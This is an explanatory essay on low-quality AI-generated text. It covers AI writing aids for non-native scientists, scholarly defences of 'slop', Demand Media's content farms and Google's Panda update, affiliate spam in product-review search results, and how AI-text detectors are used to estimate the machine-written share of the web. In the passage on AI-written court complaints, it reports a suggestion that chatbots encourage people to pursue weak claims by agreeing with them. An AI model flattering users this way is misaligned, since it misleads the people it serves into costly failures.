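English dominates international science, so researchers who write it as a second language spend extra effort on every paper. If cheap writing tools widen access, these researchers should be among the first to benefit, and there is good evidence that they have taken up the tools faster than others. *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists…* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) examined over two million biomedical papers published from 2021 to 2024. The estimated share of AI-generated sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries, and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking ones. The starting figures date from before AI writing was common, so the method probably mistakes some human sentences for generated ones. Between 2021–2022 and 2023–2024, the average share rose by 10.2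 percentage points in China and by 3.5 in the Netherlands, where people's English is among the best in the world. These rises look smaller because they compare two-year averages. The rise also tended to be larger among scientists with fewer publications and those at lower-ranked institutions.

These researchers also seem to publish more as a result. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. They compared the change in authors' output after the first sign of AI help with the change among similar authors who showed none. They guessed from names and institutions who was a native speaker. Output rose by between 43% and 89%, depending on the archive, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by between 24% and 46% for authors with Caucasian names in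 English-speaking countries. These results do not prove that the tools caused the increase, because researchers may have turned to them when they had more papers to write.

Authors gain from publishing more papers, but readers may not. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) found that non-native authors whose vocabulary became more complex improved their output relative to native speakers, but warned that denser prose shuts out non-specialists. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex writing used to go with a better chance of publication, but goes with a worse chance in AI-assisted papers. If editors can no longer take good prose as a sign of care, they may look instead at where an author works, which would take away much of what the newcomers have gained.

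Court cases are a harsher test, because a judge decides whether the document was any good. *The New Pro Se* (2026) studied US federal civil complaints filed by people without a lawyer. Complaints that appeared to be AI-written cited more law, but courts dismissed them more often and ended the cases earlier, and the people who filed them were no more likely to win. One explanation offered in the study is that the tools supply legal-sounding prose without strengthening the case. Another is that chatbots persuade people to pursue weak claims by agreeing with them.

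A simpler gain is text that would otherwise not exist. Postrel describes Locunity, a start-up that uses AI to turn recordings of public meetings into a paid newsletter on what the local council and zoning board decided. It plans to add a human reporter once an area has enough subscribers. Few people would have written up those meetings themselves, since advertising no longer pays for much local news.

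### Defences of slop itself

A few scholars go further and defend slop. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, define it by three features: it looks more competent than it is, it takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and people can mass-produce it. They argue that it keeps spreading because many things that somebody would like to read or watch interest too few people to repay the cost of making them. When that cost is close to zero, something can be worth making even if only one person wants it.

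They also compare slop with kitsch, the cheap commercial art that the critic Clement Greenberg condemned in 1939. His targets included the songs of Tin Pan Alley, which Americans now call the Great American Songbook. Scientific American similarly describes a centuries-old pattern in which each new medium produces a glut of rubbish, audiences adapt, and some later art comes out of the excess.

Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, reply that if critics' past mistakes about popular art excuse slop, they excuse spam and clickbait too. They add that slop may crowd out other art, whereas kitsch did not make other art harder to produce. They also argue that platforms create much of the demand for endless content, so meeting it is no great service. The main example in *Why Slop Matters* is a video a child generated of his father dancing, which they describe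 as a private joke, unlike mass-produced material.

That last objection seems right, and it limits how far the defence applies to the web. Text that somebody asked for is not slop by Willison's definition. A padded, inaccurate page does not serve an unusual taste when the reader was searching for how to stop a tap leaking. Kommers and colleagues also do not claim that all uses of slop are good. Their examples include pointless office reports and a dictator's propaganda.

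The marketing writer Seth Godin shifts the blame for slop away from AI. In *AI slop* (Seth's Blog, 2026), he describes a 400-page novel as slop by the second page, though its author boasted of using no AI. He would rather know who approved a text than who made it.

### What would refute the view

Crawford and the economists predict that average quality will fall, so a fall would not refute this view. The claim that filters contain low-quality text would fail if poor pages took a growing share of people's reading as their number grew, or if readers needed much longer to find what they wanted.

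The argument from many attempts depends on earlier writers continuing to publish. In the worked example, cheap tools add 200 good books to the existing 1,000, so readers would be no better off if one in five of the earlier good books stopped appearing. The argument would also fail if the new works were so alike that almost none were good. The claim about access would be weaker if second-language and first-time writers published more without gaining more readers, or if editors responded to the larger volume of writing by favouring names and institutions they already knew.

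## The view that search ranking and advertising are the cause, whoever does the writing

The arguments about crowding out and filters start from the fall in the cost of writing, but other critics blame the way websites earn money. An advertiser pays the publisher the same amount whether a visitor leaves satisfied or annoyed, and a search engine largely decides how many visitors arrive. The publisher therefore does best with the cheapest page that will rank well. Poor pages were already plentiful before machines could write them, which is what we would expect if these critics are right.

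Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, describe the conflict of interest in product reviews, where reviewers often earn affiliate commission. Readers tend to trust the pages at the top of the results because they trust their search engine. But a search engine cannot measure usefulness directly, so it measures relevance, an imperfect substitute, and reviewers work on their ranking instead of their reviews. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working well once people aim at it.

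Suppose a reviewer has $300 to spend on a page about kettles that earns one cent a visit from advertising. If she buys and tests the kettles, her advice improves, but the search engine cannot detect the testing, so the page still gets 10,000 visits and earns $100. If she instead spends the money on better headings and more links, and visits rise to 50,000, the page earns $500. If the search engine could detect the testing and sent the extra 40,000 visits to the tested page, the same advertising money would pay for careful work.

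### Demand Media and the content farms

The best-documented content farm belonged to Demand Media, a Californian company that started in 2006 by buying the how-to site eHow and a firm that sold domain names. MediaShift (2010) noted that About.com and Weblogs Inc. had already built pages around popular search terms. Demand Media did this on a larger scale, and it had to publish its figures because it sold shares to the public in January 2011.

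Demand Media's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2011, describes how the company chose what to publish. Its software looked for subjects that people were searching for, that advertisers would pay to appear beside, and that the company could cover cheaply enough to make money. Freelancers checked and edited the proposed titles, and other freelancers picked the ones they wanted to write. Editors then checked the facts and grammar, and a program checked for plagiarism. The company approved spending based on the return it predicted.

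Nicholas Spangler, who had lost his job as a reporter at *The Miami Herald*, spent a week writing for Demand Media and described it in CJR's *In Demand* (2010). On most days he could choose from about 270,000 titles, which typically paid between $3 and $15. His first article, on the medicinal uses of a conifer, took three hours and earned $15. He talked to no doctors and thought the article might be wrong. He soon learned to look for easy titles and do less research, and he finished a piece on lawnmower recalls in about 20 minutes. He earned $360 for more than 40 hours of work, or less than $9 an hour.

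One title was "How to Set Up a Pony Ride with No Ponies". Spangler suggested renting ponies, but an editor sent the article back because the title ruled them out. The editor also rejected his next suggestion, yaks and camels.

Other writers did better. Hayley Harrison, whom the company recommended to Spangler as one of its best, had published about 7,000 pieces and could earn $60 an hour when she pushed herself. Spangler found her articles concise and easy to understand. In *The Writing Life* (Los Angeles Times, 2010), another contributor compared the work to a job at McDonald's but had no patience with people who pitied her. A third told Hiar (2010), "I was completely aware that I was writing crap."

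In these accounts, careful and careless writers worked for the same rates. A writer who spent three hours on a $15 article earned $5 an hour, and one who spent 20 minutes earned $45. The editors enforced a minimum standard, but nobody paid extra for work above it.

The company's figures show that its own websites took in $13.45 per 1,000 page views in 2010, so an article whose writer was paid $15 needed about 1,100 views to recover the fee. In 2011 the sites took in $15.14 per 1,000 views, and the same article needed about 990. The revenue figures are averages across all the company's sites, and the view counts leave out the cost of editing and hosting.

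According to Managing Greatness' *Demand Media* (2010), the company reported an internal rate of return (the yearly return on the money spent) of 58% on the articles that eHow published in the third quarter of 2008. At that rate, a $15 article that repaid everything in one sum after a year would bring in $23.70. Demand Media chose which quarter to publicise and estimated some of the costs and income itself. Even if the articles were profitable, the company as a whole lost money every year from 2007 to 2011, including $22.5 million in 2009 and $18.5 million in 2011.

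By mid-2010 Demand Media had more than 2 million articles and videos online. CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy* put its output at over 5,700 pieces a day from more than 10,000 freelancers. In September 2010 its sites had nearly 59 million visitors, compared with 33 million for *The New York Times*' site.

In 2011, 54% of eHow's page views came from Google searches, and 33% of Demand Media's total revenue came from its advertising and content agreements with Google. Google supplied many of the advertisements that eHow's readers saw and kept part of the revenue from them.

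Danny Sullivan, who wrote about the search business, found signs that ranking was shaping what eHow published. In Search Engine Land's *Demand Media's IPO*, he pointed to two eHow articles called "How to Apply for a Credit Card Online" and "How to Apply Online for Credit Cards". A reader needed only one of them, and no advertiser had asked for the second. As far as Sullivan could tell, it existed only to catch people who typed the words in a different order.

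Sullivan also thought that plenty of the company's material was helpful and that plenty of poor writing came from elsewhere. Amit Singhal, the engineer then in charge of Google's ranking, had told the *Financial Times* that it was good for the world when somebody filled a gap in the information available. Spangler made a similar point about the ponies, saying that a newspaper would never have known anyone wanted such an article and could not have afforded to print it. So paying by the visit produced some useful pages as well as many poor ones.

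### What happened when Google changed the ranking

Google's Panda change came close to testing this view, because it altered the ranking while writers' tools stayed the same. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (24 February 2011) reported that the change noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. The change, which began in the United States, lowered sites that copied others, added little or were not very useful, and raised those with original research, reporting or analysis.

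Google checked the ranking change against data from a browser extension, released a week earlier, that let people block sites from their results. The change covered 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites, although Google had not used the blocking data to design it. The extension's users were probably more bothered by poor results than most people, but their choices still gave a separate check.

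The first version missed eHow, the most famous target. Fortune (2011) cited figures from Sistrix, an SEO consultancy, showing that eHow's score for prominence in search results had risen from 270 to 310, while its competitor Mahalo had lost ground. In April Google (2011) extended the change to English-language searches worldwide, started using data on blocked sites, and reached more of the less visited low-quality sites. The April update affected about another 2% of US queries. Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reported an August extension to other languages that noticeably affected 6 to 9% of queries in most of them.

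This time eHow suffered. Sistrix estimated that the site's visibility in Google had dropped by 66%, though Adweek's *Demand Media* reports that the company disputed the figure. The measurement firm comScore counted 75.5 million visitors in January 2011 but slightly fewer than 57 million in July, a drop of about a quarter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter*. Demand Media's shares, which it had sold for $17 in January, fell as low as $5.24 by the end of the year.

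Demand Media then halved its spending on cheap how-to articles, required writers to know their subjects, and removed thousands of redundant pages, which led to an accounting charge of $5.9 million. It also offered up to $350 for feature articles of up to 850 words, more than 20 times its usual top rate. The company raised its standards because the old pages had stopped bringing in enough visitors, not because the cost of writing had changed.

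Associated Content, a competitor that Yahoo had bought in 2010, was producing about 10,000 articles a week. It said that two-thirds of its material had suffered after Panda. Search Engine Land's *Panda Strikes Again* reports that Yahoo deleted 75,000 articles in late 2011 and moved the others to a new address, Yahoo Voices, hoping for a fresh start. Yahoo announced in 2014 that it would close the site. Archive Team's *Yahoo! Voices*, a page by volunteers who save copies of closing websites, lists about 1.86 million articles by nearly 52,000 contributors.

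Panda was not the only cause of the farms' decline. eHow's US visitors fell from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013, according to the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. But TheDomains (2013) reported that total page views on Demand Media's own sites rose by 21% in a year, thanks to mobile phones, while revenue per 1,000 views fell by 13%. The company blamed weak demand from advertisers as well as the loss of search visitors. Its revenue fell from $209.4 million in 2013 to $172.4 million in 2014, according to The American Genius.

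The episode also supports the view that filters can contain poor text, since a better filter accounted for much of the improvement. If filters are enough, the problem should stay small once the filter improves, but if the payments are the cause, publishers will probably look for another sort of cheap page that the new ranking accepts. Product reviews are a good place to look for such pages.

### Product reviews in 2022 and 2023

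Bevendorff and his colleagues, who work at universities in Leipzig and Weimar, wanted to test the common complaint that Google's results were getting worse. They turned product categories from two public lists into 7,392 searches, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They saved the top 20 results from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo in August 2022, and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They got Google's results through Startpage, which passes them on without identifying the searcher. DuckDuckGo's results were very similar to Bing's.

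They compared 6.6 million results with two other sets of pages. One was 122,000 results from ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages by a refined form of word counting and ignores links and clicks. The other was 79 million English-language pages from ClueWeb22, a collection of popular web pages. They counted a page as using affiliate marketing if it linked to any of nine large commission networks, so they will have missed pages that used only smaller ones.

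The last column of this table is the first divided by the second. It is only a rough guide, because some pages with affiliate links are not reviews.

| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that looked like reviews | Affiliate pages per 100 review pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 54% | 54 |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 71 |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 69 |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 46 |
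| ClueWeb22 | 2.35% | 7% | 34 |

Affiliate pages were about 12 times as common in Google's results as in ClueWeb22. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation. Someone who searches for the best headphones wants reviews, and reviews are where affiliate links usually appear. Allowing for this reduces the gap from 12 times to about 1.6 times for Google and 2.1 times for Bing. ChatNoir is probably the fairer comparison, since it answered the same searches, and it too returned fewer affiliate pages than the commercial engines. (The study's abstract puts affiliate pages in the majority of all results, but none of its detailed figures is above 42%.)

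The researchers also sorted the most frequent websites by hand. Of 45 sites in Google's results, they classed 7 as review farms, which publish low-effort lists of products, 4 as outright spam, and 1 as carrying out authentic reviews. On DuckDuckGo, 19 of 62 sites were spam. The two people doing the sorting disagreed in 12 cases about whether a site was a review farm or something better or worse, and gave the site the benefit of the doubt. A ranking program will also have difficulty telling a magazine's review section from a review farm if specialists cannot agree on the difference.

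They next checked how pages changed from the first result to the twentieth. For each position, they averaged a feature over all the pages that had appeared there. They then calculated the correlation between these averages and position. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. The top result has position 1, so a negative correlation means pages nearer the top had more of the feature.

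| Feature | Correlation with position | Pages nearer the top |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate links | −0.99 | had more |
| Words in the main text | −0.98 | were longer |
| Share of function words, such as "the" and "of" | −0.99 | had a higher share |
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.59 | had less variety |
| School grade needed to read the text | 0.94 | were easier to read |

Bevendorff and his colleagues concluded that pages near the top of search results were more heavily optimised, earned more from commission and showed signs of poorer writing. They suggested that some might have been mass-produced or even AI-generated, but did not test this. They were surprised that pages near the top repeated the keywords from their headings less often in the text, the opposite of old-fashioned keyword stuffing.

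### What the correlations can show

The correlation of −0.99 was calculated from 20 averages, each taken over a very large number of pages. Averaging removes nearly all the differences between individual pages, so the correlation across individual pages can be much weaker. Suppose the average number of affiliate links falls steadily from 6 at the first position to 3 at the twentieth, while individual pages at every position vary with a standard deviation of 8. The correlation between position and the average number of links is then −1, but the correlation between position and the number of links on individual pages is only about −0.11, and position accounts for about 1% of the variation in links.

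When the researchers reversed the calculation and tried to predict a page's position from its features, the average position stayed close to 10 whatever the feature. They did not find that adding affiliate links or padding raises a page's ranking. The cause could also run the other way, because the owner of a page that already ranks well has more to gain from adding affiliate links.

The quality measures are harder to interpret. Repetition and readability point in opposite directions. The usual formula for school grade is:

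0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

A text that averages 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of 8.0. Shortening its sentences to an average of 12 words lowers the grade to 6.8, whether or not its advice is good. Bevendorff and his colleagues treat simple text as a possible sign of mass production, but an editor who values plain language would consider it a strength.

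Another problem is that the measure of variety depends on length. Any text reuses more words as it gets longer, so the share of different words falls, and the pages near the top were longer. The differences were also small, with averages from roughly 0.415 to 0.43, a gap of about 15 different words in every 1,000. The relationship did not hold among the first five results. A higher share of function words could come from padding or from ordinary connected prose, which has more of them than a list of specifications.

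The counts of affiliate links and spam sites are therefore stronger evidence than the measures of style. They show that commercial pages, some of them worthless, do well in these searches, but nobody checked whether the advice in a typical top result is worse than the advice on page two.

### Updates that worked for a while

The study covered 11 substantial changes to Google's ranking, and spam sites usually disappeared within two weeks of a change. Two changes in August and September 2022 had the largest combined effect. They removed several spam sites, and the heaviest use of affiliate links in Google's results then dropped sharply. Between changes, affiliate pages slowly recovered. Bing's figure for the most heavily affiliated pages fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though the researchers could not tell whether Microsoft had acted or Bing had benefited from Google's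 work.

Some publishers seem to have planned for this cycle. Often a site began with apparently genuine reviews and later switched to masses of product listings copied from Amazon. Other sites had probably changed hands or been hijacked by people exploiting the old address's reputation. Most of the spam sites were dead by the end of the study. A site that costs little and earns money for a few months can still pay for itself, so removing it may not discourage the owner from starting another.

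Magazines were the most frequent new arrivals among Google's top sites. Bevendorff and his colleagues took this as a sign that a respectable publisher can do well by adding a low-quality review section to its main site. This is some of the best evidence that the payments are to blame, since these publishers already had editors, reputations and careful writers, and apparently still found such pages worth publishing.

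Press reports made the findings sound simpler than they were. The 404 Media headline *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* went beyond the evidence, and Barry Schwartz, writing on Search Engine Roundtable, doubted that Mashable's headline matched the study. The researchers found that Google's results improved somewhat over the year, as measured by affiliate spam, while vocabulary became less varied in the results of all three search engines. Fortune (2024) reported that Google had done better than its two competitors. The researchers considered whether search engines were losing, winning or fighting a constant battle, and thought a constant battle most likely.

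The study had been running for three months when ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022. Google's results contained more pages with many affiliate links before that release than a year later. Spam in product searches was therefore a serious problem before most spammers had the new tools, and this measure of it did not get worse in the tools' first year. The data stop in September 2023, so they do not cover the later period when the models became cheaper and better.

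### Optimisation and the appearance of expertise

If ranking rewards the wrong things, pages that try harder to rank should be less useful. In a study summarised by Bevendorff and colleagues, Schultheiß and others looked at something close to this by asking people to judge medical websites. The more heavily a page was optimised, the less expert it seemed to them. In related surveys and interviews, the same researchers found that ordinary German users knew little about search optimisation, and that less knowledgeable users tended to trust Google more.

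This fits the argument, but people rated how expert a page seemed, and an amateurish page can give accurate medical advice. Page ownership may also explain the relationship. A clinic selling treatments has more reason to pay for optimisation than a university hospital, and readers may distrust the clinic for other reasons.

Optimisation alone does not identify bad pages either. Lewandowski and others, also cited by Bevendorff, estimate that at least 80% of web pages use some optimisation. If so, most good pages are optimised too, and some would be hard to find without it. The argument against search ranking therefore has to be that search engines reward optimisation more than care, which is a harder claim to test.

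### What the payments cannot explain

Advertising and search ranking were in place long before late 2022. They can explain why people publish poor pages, but because they stayed much the same, they cannot by themselves explain a sudden growth in the number of those pages. The cost of writing also matters, since a page is profitable only if the income from its visits exceeds its cost. Critics of advertising concentrate on the income and on the ranking that brings the visits, while critics of AI concentrate on the cost. Demand Media's income per view rose by 42% between 2009 and 2011, a very good period for the company. Replacing a $15 article with 1,000 words from GPT-6 Sol, at 1.3 cents, cuts the cost by a factor of more than 1,000, a far larger change than any likely in advertising rates.

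The effect is greatest on obscure subjects. The internet writer Clay Shirky told CJR in 2010 that Demand Media would eventually run out of questions it could answer at a profit, though he did not know whether that would take 2 years or 50. Suppose that 1 million possible titles would each draw at least 1,000 visits, 10 million would draw at least 100, and 100 million would draw at least 10. Demand Media earned about 1.5 cents a visit in 2011. At that rate, a $15 article is worth commissioning only for the first million titles, but if an article costs 15 cents, all 100 million are worth publishing.

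Cheap text generation also removes the limit that staffing put on output. Demand Media had to keep recruiting thousands of people to write for $15. The 18 generated sites that He and Govindan traced to one owner held over 290,000 posts, which would have taken Demand Media's entire workforce about 51 days at its 2010 rate. The content farms of that period would very likely have published at this speed if they could.

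Some of the growth also comes from writing that does not depend on search or advertising. People sent suspicious stories to *Clarkesworld* in the hope of a fee and filed AI-written complaints in US courts in the hope of winning. A broader version of the argument would cover these cases, since editors and courts also have to judge large numbers of documents by imperfect signs of quality. But changing how Google ranks pages or how advertisers pay for them would not reduce the number of stories sent to *Clarkesworld*.

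The payments still matter on the web itself, because cheaper writing adds few commercial pages if nobody can earn money from them. One could separate the effect of advertising money from that of cheaper writing by comparing subjects where a visit is worth a lot, such as credit cards, with subjects where it is worth almost nothing. If advertising money drives the growth, generated pages should have multiplied much faster in the first group. If they have grown just as fast in the second, they are spreading for reasons that a change in ranking or advertising would not address.

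## How much of the web is machine-generated

Published estimates of how much of the web's text comes from language models range from about 10% to about 50%. Much of the difference arises because some researchers sampled from all web pages and others only from new websites or new articles. The estimates also depend on the method of counting, because researchers identify machine-generated text by running their samples through detectors, which make mistakes.

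### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. Language models choose likely words more often than people do, so their text tends to be more predictable, even to other language models. Perplexity, the usual measure of unpredictability, is a poor test by itself because a text on an unusual subject has high perplexity whoever wrote it. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) describes a detector that allows for this by using two language models. It divides the text's perplexity by a measure of how unexpected one model's predictions are according to the other, and a low result suggests that a machine wrote the text.

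As an invented example, suppose a machine-generated passage about a rare beetle scores 6 for unpredictability and a gardener's own passage about lawns scores 4. On that measure alone, the beetle passage looks more human. But if scoring the two models' predictions against each other gives 8 for the beetle passage and 4 for the lawn passage, dividing each passage's first score by its second gives 0.75 and 1. The lower ratio correctly identifies the beetle passage as machine-generated.

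Other detectors learn to tell human text from generated text by training on many examples of known origin. Pangram, a company that sells detection software, also gives away a version called Open Pangram, which scores a text from 0 (human) to 1 (generated). *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited, and higher scores as generated. Editing by a model leaves traces that a program can learn. In that study, for example, "notably" appeared 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text.

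The two kinds of detector disagree most about text that a person and a model produced together. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 258 such texts in English. Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%, so what counts as machine-written depends partly on the detector.

Both kinds of detector do badly on short text. He and Govindan report that in one test Binoculars missed 4% of generated texts at 256 tokens and 20% at 128. Detectors can also mistake well-known passages for machine-written text, because a language model easily predicts passages that appeared many times in its training data. He and Govindan's program classed a site that hosts the Bible as machine-written. Repeated material, such as disclaimers at the foot of a page, can also mislead a detector.

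### Why raw counts mislead

Suppose a sample contains 10,000 pages, of which 500 (5%) are machine-generated. A detector catches 80% of the generated pages (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones (its false positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pages | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Human pages | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| All pages | 495 | 9,505 | 10,000 |

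The detector is right about 99% of human pages, but about a fifth of its flags (95 out of 495) are wrong because there are 19 times as many human pages as generated ones. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) gives a false positive rate of 9.24% for a rival product, Originality. At that rate the detector would flag 878 human pages, more than all the generated pages in the sample, so most flags would be wrong.

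A detector's flag is therefore weak evidence that any one text is machine-generated. Visokay and colleagues describe a case from the Caine Prize for African Writing in October 2026. Days after the award, the organisers put the winning story under review because a journalist had reported that a detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

The total can be accurate even when many of the flags are wrong. The flagged share consists of the generated pages that the detector catches and the human pages that it wrongly flags:

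flagged share = generated share × sensitivity + (1 − generated share) × false positive rate

Rearranging this gives the generated share:

generated share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the example, this correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, gives (4.95% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 3.95 / 79 = 5%, which is the true share. The raw share of 4.95% was close only by luck, because the 95 wrong flags nearly made up for the 100 missed pages. If 40% of the pages were generated, the same detector would flag only 32.6%.

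The correction works only if the error rates are right, and which error rate matters more depends on how common generated text is. This table shows the corrected estimates for two flagged shares under different error rates.

| Error rates | If the detector flags 4.95% | If the detector flags 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 80%, false positive rate 1% | 5.0% | 62.0% |
| Sensitivity 80%, false positive rate 3% | 2.5% | 61.0% |
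| Sensitivity 60%, false positive rate 1% | 6.7% | 83.1% |

When generated text is rare, a small error in a detector's assumed false positive rate can halve the estimate of how much there is. The detector's sensitivity matters much more when generated text is common.

Error rates from a laboratory test may not hold on real web pages. Visokay and colleagues set the detector Open Pangram to wrongly flag 1% of human-written text in a test collection. It flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022, when hardly any text was machine-generated, and 28.5% of pages from that period that mixed English with another language. Counting flagged pages without correcting for these errors would have overstated how much of the web was machine-generated, especially among bilingual pages.

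Estimates also depend on how researchers treat doubtful cases. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI", but also counting "mixed" verdicts and accepting less confident ones raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold.

### All the pages on the web

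Visokay and colleagues made the most careful attempt so far to estimate how much of the whole public web is machine-generated. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots, dated January 2019 to August 2026, in Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of roughly monthly snapshots of the web. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words.

They scored every page with Open Pangram, and also scored pages containing English with Binoculars. To measure false positives, they treated every flag on a page from before 2022 as a mistake. They checked this assumption by running Pangram 4, a newer commercial detector, on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two. They measured sensitivity on texts they knew to be generated. They then applied a more elaborate form of the correction above to each combination of language, page length, type of web address and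 position in the web's link network, and weighted the results by the number of pages in each group.

An estimated 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained generated or AI-edited text. The margin of error is less than one percentage point either way if the statistical model behind the estimate is right. The share grew by 4.6 points a year from early 2023 to January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

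Generated or AI-edited text was more common on less connected websites, as ranked by PageRank. It appeared on 11.6% of pages on the best-connected sites, which include Wix, the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5% of pages on the least connected 90% of sites. These less connected sites mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The least connected 99% of sites accounted for about four-fifths of the increase in such text since the end of 2021.

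The machine-generated share was 29.5% for addresses ending in .com, 6.1% for .edu and 5.8% for .gov. It was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. This last figure is the least reliable in the study, because Open Pangram caught only 36% of the generated text in the non-English test collection. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram lists AI translations among the texts its newer commercial detector can't judge, and translations are presumably common on pages with no English.

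Binoculars, the second detector, flagged only 8 to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest snapshots. The researchers themselves described it as close to uninformative on real web pages, so the 23.6% figure depends almost entirely on Open Pangram and on how well they measured its errors.

The Pew Research Center, a US polling and research organisation, got a much lower figure using the same archive and detector. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. Open Pangram found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of the July 2026 pages. The pattern across types of address was similar, with about 9% of .com pages flagged in early 2026 and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

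This is a raw count, and it includes AI-edited text because the researchers counted any page that scored 0.2 or more. According to Pew Research Center's published methodology for the study, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, probably all by mistake. The researchers also ran about 62,000 pages through one of Pangram's commercial detectors, and the two agreed on 96% of them. But two detectors that each flagged a random 5% of pages would agree about 90% of the time. On a scale that corrects for chance agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the study's two detectors scored 0.61.

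The same study found a far higher share among recent pages. In the July 2026 sample, 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI. But only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date that a program can read, and these may well be unrepresentative, since news sites and blogs date their pages more often than local businesses do.

### New websites and new articles

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also looked at new material. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they sampled web addresses that were first saved that month by the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages. They took the earliest saved copy of each page, kept only English text, and ran the detector on the longest paragraph if it had at least 100 words.

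The study compared four AI-text detectors and chose version 3 of Pangram's commercial detector, partly because it gave the same scores whether a text appeared alone or inside a web page's code. Binoculars' detection rate was 11 percentage points lower for text in web code. By mid-2025, Pangram classed about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT. The study also tested six common beliefs about the effects of this growth.

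The archive sometimes first saves a page well after it was published. These older pages are counted as new, so the true share among new pages would be somewhat higher than 35%.

The highest estimate comes from Graphite, a company that sells search-engine optimisation and other marketing services. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) took 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl with publication dates between January 2020 and March 2026, ran each through three commercial detectors (Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero) and averaged the results. An article counted as AI-generated if most of it appeared to come from a model, though for GPTZero a verdict of "mixed" was enough.

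The share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two. It has stayed level since, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. Graphite suspects, based on a separate study of its own, that publishers stopped expanding because generated articles do poorly in search. Graphite sells help with search ranking, so it has some interest in that explanation, though less obviously in the count itself.

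In Graphite's tests, its detectors flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT as machine-generated and missed fewer than 2% of 6,000 articles that the researchers generated with recent models. Correcting for error rates this low would hardly change the total. But the researchers generated the test articles with a fixed set of instructions and did not test drafts that a person had rewritten, which detectors are more likely to miss.

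The sample may also lean towards commercial publishers, because it includes only pages with a hidden label that identifies them to search engines as articles. Publishing software often adds this label automatically, but site owners who care about search ranking have the most reason to make sure it is there.

### American newspapers

Newspapers are a useful comparison because they have editors and, usually, named writers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska et al., 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram's detector labelled 5.2% of them as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, about 9% in total. In an outside test, the detector wrongly flagged 0.08% of human texts, so false positives can account for very little of this.

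Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 used AI in 1.7% of articles, and smaller ones in 9.3%. Weather had the highest AI scores of any subject. The detector flagged 81% of weather reports at Advance Publications, a newspaper group that tells readers it uses AI for these reports. Across all subjects, rates ranged from below 1% at some groups to above 15% at others.

The detector flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, compared with 8% of English ones. To test whether machine translation might explain the difference, the researchers translated 300 English articles into 12 languages. Translation usually made the detector less likely to flag an article, so it is probably not the main reason for the difference.

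The Russell team also looked at opinion articles in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The detector flagged 4.5% of them, compared with 0.7% of the same papers' news articles. Outside contributors, including senators and chief executives, wrote many of the flagged opinion articles. The low figure for news suggests that the detector does not flag prose merely because it is polished and modern.

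The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand, and only seven mentioned that the writer had used AI, so readers would rarely have known. The researchers, some of whom work for Pangram, also compared Pangram's results with GPTZero's on 1,000 articles. GPTZero's labels matched 98% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78% of its "AI" labels. The disagreement probably comes mostly from articles that mix human and AI writing.

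### Why the figures differ

| Study | What the researchers counted | Detector | Corrected for errors? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
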